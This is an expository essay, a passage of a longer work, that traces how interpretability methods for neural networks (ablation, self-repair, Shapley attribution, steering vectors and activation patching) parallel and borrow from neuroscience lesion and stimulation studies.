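In 1861 Paul Broca, a physician in Paris, examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but could say little except "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that people need this region to speak. In 1874 Carl Wernicke linked damage in the left temporal lobe to trouble understanding speech. According to *One hundred years of neuropsychology*, physicians of the period came to regard damaged areas as the "seats" of the lost functions and expected each new patient to add to what they knew.

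Karl Lashley doubted that specific functions were localized in specific parts of the cortex. In the 1920s he removed parts of the cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. Their errors increased with the amount of tissue he removed, but its location hardly mattered. He concluded that one part of the cortex can often take over the function of another, an idea he called equipotentiality. *Embodied Cognition* notes that the search for localized functions continued despite his findings and spread to many other abilities.

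A single lesion also can't rule out that the impaired task is just harder. If damage to area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, damage almost anywhere might affect task 1 first. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber addressed this problem with the double dissociation, in which the researcher looks for a second lesion, in area B, that impairs task 2 and spares task 1. Difficulty alone can't explain both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses Broca's and Wernicke's areas as its example and concludes only that the two areas are relatively independent.

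A double dissociation between two tasks need not mean that each has its own module. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a long line of work in which distributed networks produced double dissociations without a module for each task. In 1995, for instance, David Plaut damaged an artificial network that converted written words into meanings. Damage to one pathway impaired performance on abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another did the reverse, although both pathways helped process both kinds of word.

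### Distant effects, recovery and a howling radio

A lesion can also disturb distant healthy tissue that used to receive signals from the damaged area. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this diaschisis. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* traces the idea to his 1897 textbook, the word to 1902 and the mature theory to 1914. In milder cases, the lost ability returns as the distant areas recover. A physician who tests the patient too early will therefore attribute too much of the loss to the damaged area.

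Recovery after a lesion is hard to interpret. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that when an animal regains an ability, either the lesioned area was never directly involved or another area has taken over.

The psychologist Richard Gregory thought that researchers were misreading even the immediate symptoms. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't make the part "a suppressor for howling". The symptom shows what the remaining parts do without the missing one. Gregory had made this argument in print by 1961, and Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later tested it by removing transistors from a simulated microprocessor.

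Better tools did not remove these difficulties. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes work in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory with rats that had learned to press a lever in a certain pattern. When the researchers silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do it. One injection accidentally damaged the tissue, so Ölveczky permanently destroyed the area to compare the effects. After the permanent lesions, the skill came back on its own.

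*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) explained the same discrepancy in songbirds. Suddenly silencing a brain area called Nif badly degraded the birds' courtship songs, but after the researchers destroyed Nif, the songs recovered within days. Silencing Nif had disrupted HVC, an area that receives signals from Nif and helps control song. After a permanent lesion, HVC had time to adjust its activity, and the songs recovered as it did.

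Neuroscientists would call Nif's role here permissive rather than instructive, because HVC needs some normal level of input from Nif, but the song doesn't depend on instructions from it. More than a century after von Monakow suspected such effects at a distance, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told The Scientist (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*) that one could have suspected them, but that nobody had shown them so explicitly.

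### How the word reached AI

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, is usually credited with bringing the word "ablation" into the field, in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He had in mind removing one component of a program and measuring how much worse the program did. In machine learning, an "ablation study" still often means rebuilding a system without one of its design features. Interpretability researchers use the word for changing one part of a trained network.

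Ablation is older than modern interpretability. In 1988 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to understand networks as well as make them smaller. Most later work on removing units focused on size. The best-known paper from that work is *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Yann LeCun and colleagues.

### What to put in the gap

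A surgeon who removes tissue leaves nothing in its place, but later layers in an artificial network always need a number as input, so a researcher who ablates a unit has to replace its output with some value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a chosen set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the unit's output on another input, picked at random.

Suppose a unit always outputs 5, and a later unit subtracts 5 from that output. The result is normally 0, and the first unit carries no information about the input. Zero ablation of the first unit changes the result to −5, which may disrupt everything after it, and a researcher might conclude that the first unit was vital. Its role is permissive, like Nif's, but zero ablation makes it look instructive. Mean or resample ablation would leave its output at 5 and change nothing.

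Now suppose the unit outputs 4 for half of all inputs and 6 for the rest, so that the reader's result is −1 or +1. The table shows the average squared error each method causes in that result.

| Unit's normal output | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 6, equally often | 26 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, all three methods remove the same information, because the reader's result no longer depends on the current input. Zero ablation adds an error of 25 unrelated to that information. Mean ablation causes the smallest error but gives the reader a 5, which it never normally receives. Resample ablation uses only normal values, but it is noisier, and half the time it supplies the right value by chance.

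In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, and they suspected that the model had this kind of dependence on average values. They were studying how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They used mean ablation, which required choosing sentences to average over. Every test sentence repeats one name, and the model uses the repetition to find the answer. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved this clue, so they averaged over similar sentences with three different names.

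Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had found the reverse in an image classifier, where setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. The mean can never do worse in the table because the table assumes that the layer reading the units only adds and subtracts. Real layers are nonlinear, and units with a ReLU may well output 0 for so many images that 0 is a more typical value than the mean. So no single replacement value is safe for every network. In 2024 Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed searching for the constant that harms the network least.

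### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and his colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know why some networks do well on new data while others only memorize their training examples. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer one on the simple photographs in CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one on the larger ImageNet dataset. For some of the networks, they shuffled part of the labels so that memorizing was the only way to get those examples right. Then they set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured how fast accuracy fell.

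Under ablation, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorized shuffled labels. Ablation also did more harm to networks that generalized poorly when the labels were not shuffled. Of 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Adding random noise to all units at once, which disturbs mixtures of units as well as single ones, also reduced accuracy more in the memorizing networks.

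Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units were more important to a network, using a selectivity index modelled on those used in neuroscience. They calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between units' selectivity and the harm done by removing them. It was 0.095 for the digit network, close to no relationship, and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers. They warned that methods built around selective units, including activation maximization, might be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for whole classes of image, not for simpler features.

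Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class separately. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to detect from overall accuracy.

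For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. This is weak evidence that those units matter, because with 365 classes the largest drop will usually be sizeable even if the unit does little. Better evidence comes from which classes were affected. Removing a waterfall unit, for example, lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing the five most useful units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

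In their comparison of brains and artificial networks, Barrett and colleagues noted that even in Zhou's data, a unit's selectivity was only weakly related to its importance, with a correlation of about 0.22 in absolute value. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Two of the three authors had written the paper that Zhou criticized, so they weren't neutral, but both sides' figures support this reading. They reported that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, a measure from research on shrinking networks, was a better guide to its importance. Zhou's group had also found this measure useful.

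Barrett and colleagues also explained that neuroscientists could not settle the question themselves because removing one chosen neuron from an animal is technically very hard. It had mostly been possible in theoretical models. Artificial networks don't pose that difficulty, but both image studies used zero ablation, and neither could measure what a unit contributes if another unit can replace it. Leavitt and Morcos later gave this redundancy as a reason single-unit ablations can mislead, and instead changed selectivity during training.

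### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered by accident that some attention heads can take over when others are removed. They had traced the GPT-2 task to a circuit of 26 heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they removed all three at once. Their measure of success, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

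*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that when certain attention heads in GPT-2 small were disabled, other heads took over their function. It suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't come to rely on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off.

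The method compares two measures of a layer's importance. In this kind of model, each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next word. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the chosen word's score. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it, making the total effect at least as large.

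McGrath and colleagues tested whether later parts of a model compensate when a layer is ablated, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They used resample ablation, taking replacement values from 15 other prompts to average out the noise. When a middle layer was ablated, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score. The relationship between a layer's direct effect and the later compensation was closest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance.

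Sometimes a later attention layer compensated by contributing more than before, as the backup heads had, and sometimes layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. To illustrate the second case, suppose an early part adds 1 to a score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. If researchers remove the early part, the later part no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The model appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage, although no other part has taken over the early part's function.

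Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

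Part of the repair comes from layer normalization, in which a language model divides its running total by a measure of that total's size before computing its scores. Suppose one head contributes 1 to a word's score and everything else contributes 4, with a divisor of 1. If removing the head also shrinks the divisor to 0.9, the score falls from 5 to 4/0.9, or about 4.44. It has dropped by about 0.56 instead of 1, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step, a figure they regard as a rough indication.

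The step also makes the choice of replacement value important again. When they ablated one head on the words where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in about 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all cases with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed. They also warn more broadly that an ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, so some "repair" may just be odd behaviour in an abnormal situation, much like the howling of Gregory's radio.

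More recent evidence suggests that much of the cancelling happens without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing a layer's contribution should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which an observer could mistake for repair. But this can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, which is one of the two families without the pattern.

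### Compensation without learning

A damaged brain can change its connections over days or months. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons that zebra finches need for singing. The song was badly disturbed for about two months before it recovered. The models in Wang's and McGrath's experiments can't recover this way, because their weights stay the same between the removal and the test. The backup heads take over within a single run of the model, and do so every time the researchers repeat the run.

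Retraining is the artificial counterpart of slow recovery after a lesion. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes et al., 2019) removed about 80% of the filters in an image network's most important layers. After further training, the network's accuracy returned to within four percentage points of the original.

Brains also respond immediately to damage, which is a closer parallel to self-repair, though the response doesn't always help. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when experimenters silenced the motor cortex of monkeys, neurons in premotor areas on both sides of the brain changed their activity at once, but the animals' grasping was still impaired. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on hippocampal neurons that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. When the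 researchers silenced those neurons with light, other neurons that had been quiet immediately became active. Unlike the backup heads, these neurons did not preserve the behaviour, and the animals lost their preference for the place.

In 2016 David Barrett, Sophie Denève and Christian Machens proposed that neural circuits compensate for lost neurons instantly, with no change in their connections. In their models, excitation and inhibition are tightly balanced, and when one neuron stops firing, the others immediately adjust to preserve the signal. Beyond a certain amount of damage, the balance fails and the signal is lost. This theory is the closest match in neuroscience to how transformers compensate for removed parts. The mechanisms differ, but in both cases a small effect after removing a part may mean that other parts compensated at once.

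Ablating part of an artificial network gives later parts no time to adapt, which makes it like Otchy's sudden silencing and unlike a permanent lesion. Ablation can therefore exaggerate a part's importance by disrupting the parts downstream, and understate it by causing other parts to take over its function. Both errors can occur in the same experiment.

### Redundant parts and Shapley values

Suppose a system's output is max(A, B), the larger of two values, and both are 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Someone who removed parts one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though removing both reduces the output to 0.

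*Methods matter* reports that animals have only brief difficulty making rapid eye movements after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but that the difficulty persists if they lose both.

Wang and colleagues used a similar example, with two identical circuits, A and B, either of which is enough, to show why a circuit that performs as well as the whole model may still be an incomplete explanation. They suggest removing the same parts from the proposed circuit and the full model, then checking that both get worse by the same amount. If the proposed circuit contains only A, removing A reduces its output to 0 while the full model still outputs 1, which reveals that the proposed circuit is missing B. Their own circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make it fail, they found some for which the two results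 differed by 87% of the model's original score.

Another approach is to share out the credit. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among players who may depend on one another. One adds the players in every possible order, notes how much each raises the total on joining, and averages:

*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

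Here *S* is the set of players who joined before player *i*, and *v* is what a set achieves together. In the example, if A joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, B gets the full credit. Each part's Shapley value is therefore ½, and the two values add up to the whole output.

But a Shapley value doesn't reveal how the parts work together. Replace the maximum with a minimum, so that the system needs both parts:

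| Output rule | Both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The Shapley value gives two parts that can replace each other the same values as two that are both indispensable. A researcher can tell these cases apart only by looking at the separate effects before they are averaged. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes a similar point about paths through a network. With *k* paths, each path has up to 2*ᵏ*⁻¹ different effects, depending on which of the others the researcher has also altered, and the Shapley value averages them all into one number.

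Neuroscientists had multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in 2004, when Alon Keinan and colleagues published *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*. The method estimates each region's contribution from experiments that disable several regions at once. Keinan's team tried it on a computer model of a neural circuit and on data from animals in which experimenters had temporarily deactivated brain areas.

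Sixteen years later Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied Shapley values to image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). Trying every order is impossible with thousands of units, so they developed an algorithm that does most of its computation on the units that seem to matter. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large classifier. They also used the method to find filters responsible for biased predictions about faces.

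The similarity between the two procedures is weak evidence of borrowing, because both groups could have taken the idea directly from Shapley. Ghorbani and Zou built on work, some of it their own, that used Shapley values to rank input features and training examples. It is unclear whether they knew of Keinan's paper. Other machine-learning researchers knew of it, since *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) lists it in its references.

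*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applied the neuroscientists' version to modern networks under its own name. Claus Hilgetag, a neuroscientist, worked on both this paper and Keinan's. The 2025 paper extends the method from a single measure, such as accuracy, to outputs with many parts by calculating a unit's contribution to each part separately. Applying this to the places network would have shown the bed unit's effect on youth hostels, which the average concealed.

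### A borrowed method and a missed warning

Interpretability researchers borrowed ablation from neuroscience, at least in the form Morcos's group used. The procedure matches the one used in neuroscience, two members of the group had studied neural circuits, and their paper cites neuroscience for its selectivity index and for the view that unselective neurons can be useful. Mozer and Smolensky's version came earlier, 127 years after Broca studied his patient and two years after backpropagation became widely known. They may not have needed neuroscience to think of it, since engineers have long tested machines by removing parts.

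Barrett's theory described immediate compensation in 2016, but interpretability researchers didn't find the backup heads until 2022. They could easily have learned of the theory sooner, since Morcos and colleagues, who included Barrett, cited it in 2018, and McGrath's group later worked at the same company. Knowing the theory would not have identified the backup heads, but it would have given researchers a reason to remove parts in groups from the start. Keinan already had a method for doing so. *Neuron Shapley* presented a counterpart 16 years later, and the first traceable link from Keinan's method to interpretability research came after 21 years.

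Interpretability researchers had less to borrow from neuroscience when choosing what value to put in place of an activation. Neuroscientists can silence a neuron, but they can seldom hold it at its average firing rate or give it the activity it had on another trial. Most of their experiments therefore correspond to zero ablation, which Wang's group abandoned.

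## Stimulation, steering and activation patching

Researchers can remove part of a system to test whether the system needs it, or add activity to see what it causes. Neuroscientists add activity with electric current or light. Interpretability researchers change a model's activations, either by adding numbers to them or by copying in activations from another run.

### Reports from awake patients

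In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on awake epilepsy patients in Montreal. He touched the surface of the brain with an electrode and asked them what they experienced. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews what patients reported in his and later studies. Current in the primary visual cortex reliably produces a small spot of light called a phosphene, which one patient compared to "a star in the sky". Its position matches the part of the visual field that the stimulated tissue serves. When later visual areas are stimulated, patients often notice nothing. Some of Penfield's patients reported faces or remembered scenes, but several recent studies produced only spots of light or colour. The recent studies mostly used a higher frequency of current, which may explain the difference.

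A patient's report is more convincing if a separate measurement agrees with it. One patient saw a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a colour-sensitive site, and recordings from the same electrode showed that the site responded most to blue-purple. Results for faces conflict. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of face-selective sites caused face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating a well-known face area produced either nothing or a phosphene (a perceived flash of light).

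Monkeys cannot describe what they see, but they can learn to signal when they notice an electrical current applied to the brain. This takes thousands of training trials if the current is applied outside the primary visual cortex. Even then, the animal usually reports only whether the current was present, so the experimenter learns little about what the animal experienced.

### Current measured in moving dots

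Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, measured how an electric current in the cortex affects perception. They stimulated the middle temporal area (MT), where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion and neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same direction. A monkey watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, then looked towards one of two lights to indicate the direction. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed 10 microamperes through an electrode at one site in MT.

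If the monkey relies on these neurons, the current should make it choose their preferred direction more often. The researchers estimated the effect with logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*s*)))

Here *P* is the probability of choosing the preferred direction, and *x* is the percentage of dots moving together in that direction, negative if they move the opposite way. *s* is 1 with the current on and 0 with it off. Dividing *b*₂ by *b*₁ gives the percentage of dots that would have to move together to have the same effect as the current. Suppose *b*₀ is 0, *b*₁ is 0.1 and *b*₂ is 0.77. With purely random dots, the monkey chooses the preferred direction 50% of the time without the current and 68% with it. Without the current, 7.7% of the dots would have to move in the preferred direction to produce the same 68%.

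In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report applying current at 62 sites in three monkeys. It had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it biased the monkey's choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. The current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move together at one site, and another 20.1% at a second.

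They also ruled out some other explanations. Stimulating two sites that were only a quarter of a millimetre apart but preferred opposite directions biased the monkey in opposite directions. The effect mostly disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the site served. The preferred directions had no fixed relation to the eye movements the monkey used to answer, so the current probably wasn't just triggering an eye movement. In earlier lesion experiments, damage to MT had raised the percentage of moving dots a monkey needed to judge direction by a factor of three to eight, though the animal recovered within a week if the lesion was small.

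Cicmil and Krug report that raising the current to 80 microamperes removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task, probably because the current spread to neurons with other preferences. A neuron's tuning also does not reliably predict its effects. Stimulating depth-sensitive sites in MT biased judgements of large differences in depth but not of small ones, even though some MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance in judging small ones.

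### Patterns that brains never produce

Optogenetics lets experimenters choose which kinds of cell to excite. In one study of rats judging sounds, disturbing the auditory cortex as a whole only made the rats less accurate. Targeting only the neurons that project from there to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, shifted the rats' choices in the direction that the neurons' preferred frequencies predicted.

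Stimulating the right cells can still put them in an unnatural state. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, point out that the patterns of activity during a task usually fill only a small part of the space of possible patterns. They call this part the intrinsic manifold. If two neurons always fire at equal rates, for example, their manifold is the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). Exciting only the first might move the pair from (1, 1) to (3, 1), a state the brain never produces by itself.

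Random stimulation of a large population of neurons will nearly always push its activity off the manifold. If the natural activity of *n* neurons fills a flat region of *k* dimensions, a random push has only about √(*k*/*n*) of its length within that region. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 neurons, that is a tenth. The MT experiments avoided much of this problem because neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions of motion, so a crude current that excites them together roughly imitates the effect of a moving stimulus.

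Jazayeri and Afraz warn that an off-manifold perturbation can engage "extraneous pathways" and change behaviour in misleading ways. Their example is an experiment that stimulated single cone cells in people's retinas, at a finer scale than any natural image would. The participants saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Someone who began studying colour vision this way might have missed the basic fact that it depends on three kinds of cone. A perturbation that doesn't change behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the neurons may affect behaviour when they fire in natural patterns that the experimenter did not reproduce.

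### Adding a vector to a language model

Steering changes a model's activations while it processes a text:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The vector *h* holds the activations at one layer, *v* is the steering vector, and *α* sets its strength. The model's weights stay the same. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained *v* by running a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the model normally continued with an insult. When they added *v* to the activations, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

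They also built a vector for weddings. Steering GPT-2 XL with it at the best layer produced wedding words in more than 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without steering. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples, which should cancel out the peculiarities of any single pair. They could also use a negative *α* to make a behaviour less likely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties that are directions of this kind.

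If a later part of the model reads a weighted sum *w*·*h*, steering raises that sum by *α*(*w*·*v*), in proportion to the strength. This stops being a good description as *α* grows, partly because language models rescale their activations before each layer uses them. Take *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), and suppose that the next layer divides its input by its length:

| Strength *α* | Activations after steering | After rescaling |
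|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 5 | (8, 4) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 50 | (53, 4) | (1.00, 0.08) |

If the second number represents everything else about the text, strong steering nearly erases that information. The model then writes about little except the added concept, or it stops making sense. Turner and colleagues measured some of this damage. When they steered a model called OPT to continue negative film reviews positively, it did so 56% of the time, compared with 45% without steering, but its text scored about 2.2 times worse on a measure of fluency. The wedding vector hardly affected answers to factual questions.

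The best-known demonstration came in May 2024 from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who took their direction from a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature at ten times its highest normal value in Claude 3 Sonnet and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version that brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. The demonstration leaves little doubt that the feature can make the model write about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, for the same reason that stimulating MT with 80 microamperes was a poor test of what MT neurons do.

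### A debate taken from cognitive neuroscience

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced their version of steering with a debate from cognitive neuroscience between two views that David Barack and John Krakauer had contrasted in 2021. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations. Zou and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability follows the first view and has trouble with complex behaviour, and they propose representation engineering as an approach based on the second.

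Their method for finding directions, Linear Artificial Tomography, copies the steps of a brain-imaging study. They design stimuli and a task, record activity, and fit a linear model to it. To study honesty, for example, they compare activations on a task that requires honesty with activations on a reference task that does not. They used the resulting directions to raise a model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

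*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes representation engineering as partly inspired by neuroscience, which is accurate for its framing and recording procedure. But the earlier work on changing activations that Zou and colleagues review in their representation engineering paper is all from machine learning, and none of it involves stimulating brains. They also overstate how new the Hopfieldian view was to machine learning when they write that it had no analogue there. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Paul Smolensky were already describing neural networks in terms of distributed patterns in the 1980s.

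### Asking a model what it notices

In October 2025 Anthropic published experiments that resemble Penfield's more closely. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey added the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. VentureBeat reports that Claude responded to the concept of betrayal with "I'm experiencing something that feels like an intrusive thought about 'betrayal'." According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the added concept on only about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse.

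Penfield and Lindsey both added activity that no outside stimulus had caused, and relied on what the patient or model said to learn its effect. Lindsey knew which concept he had added, so he could mark an answer right or wrong, whereas Penfield had no independent record of what a patient should experience. But a vector for betrayal makes the word "betrayal" more likely whether or not the model detects anything, just as the wedding vector produced wedding words. Naming the concept is therefore weak evidence of introspection. Lindsey was more interested in how the model can detect that a concept has been injected.

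Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected a moderate share of injections and never reported one when there was none. A model that simply agreed with the question would have produced many false alarms. The paper attributes the ability to detect injections largely to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open-source models and found that they could often detect that something had happened but could not reliably name the concept. When they guessed wrong, they tended to choose common, concrete words such as "apple". The models seem closer to the monkeys, which learned to signal a current without describing it, than to Penfield's patients. But the monkeys needed thousands of trials, while Lindsey says that Claude developed the ability without being trained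 for it. None of these experiments tests whether a model experiences anything.

### Activation patching

Steering adds the same vector whatever the input. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. This is like the resample ablation described earlier, except that researchers choose the second input to differ from the first in one particular respect.

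Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the method to causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to find out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. It rests on the philosopher David Lewis's work on counterfactuals from 1973, and James Robins, Sander Greenland and Judea Pearl later defined the quantities involved. The main one is the indirect effect:

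IE = *m*(*x*, with *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x*, with *z* set to *z*₂)

Here *x* is the input, *m* is some measure of the output, and *z* is the component being tested. The researcher replaces the component's normal value, *z*₁, with *z*₂.

In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", a model may score "she" higher than "he" as the next word. Suppose *m*, the score for "she" minus the score for "he", is 2 for this sentence and −1 if "man" replaces "nurse". The researchers keep "nurse" in the sentence but give one neuron the value it had with "man". If *m* falls to 1.4, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.6, a fifth of the total change of 3.

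Atticus Geiger and colleagues used similar swaps to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. If part of the network stores one of the algorithm's intermediate results, copying that part's activations from another run should change the answer exactly as swapping that result would in the algorithm. Their later method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions to swap. However, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof that if the learned mapping is complicated enough, it can match any network to any algorithm.

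In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where a model stores facts. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one location at a time. Among locations in the early part of the prompt, the middle layers at the last word of the name had the largest effect in recovering the answer. Meng's team concluded that these layers retrieve the fact, and developed a way to change it by editing the layers' weights.

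Interpretability researchers built activation patching using mathematics from statistics, and neuroscientists have no close equivalent. They would have to record every neuron in an area on one trial and impose the same activity on another, with the rest of the brain in a known state. Optogenetic stimulation of chosen cells is the closest technique, but Jazayeri and Afraz point out that experimenters can rarely describe the state a perturbation produces.

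### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that patching results gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit. Meng had reasoned that if patching shows that a fact is in certain layers, those should be the layers to edit. Hase's team compared, fact by fact, how strongly Meng's method pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where the method had found little sign of the fact.

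The two experiments test different things. A fact that a model retrieves in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and changing it anywhere on the way can change the answer. Similarly, stimulating the nerves of an arm will move it, but the decision to reach happens elsewhere. Newsome's group had to rule out this kind of explanation by checking that their current wasn't just moving the monkeys' eyes. Hase's result is therefore compatible with Meng's account of where the model retrieves facts, but it means that a successful edit can't confirm that account. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* applies the same lesson to neuroscience, where researchers often infer that neurons are responsible for a behaviour because stimulating them changes it.

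Patching can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of whole neurons. In their simplest example, a network turns an input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output equals *x*, which reaches it only through the third activation. The first activation also equals *x* but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

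Now run the network on 1 and on 5, and patch the direction halfway between the first two axes from the second run into the first:

| Run | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
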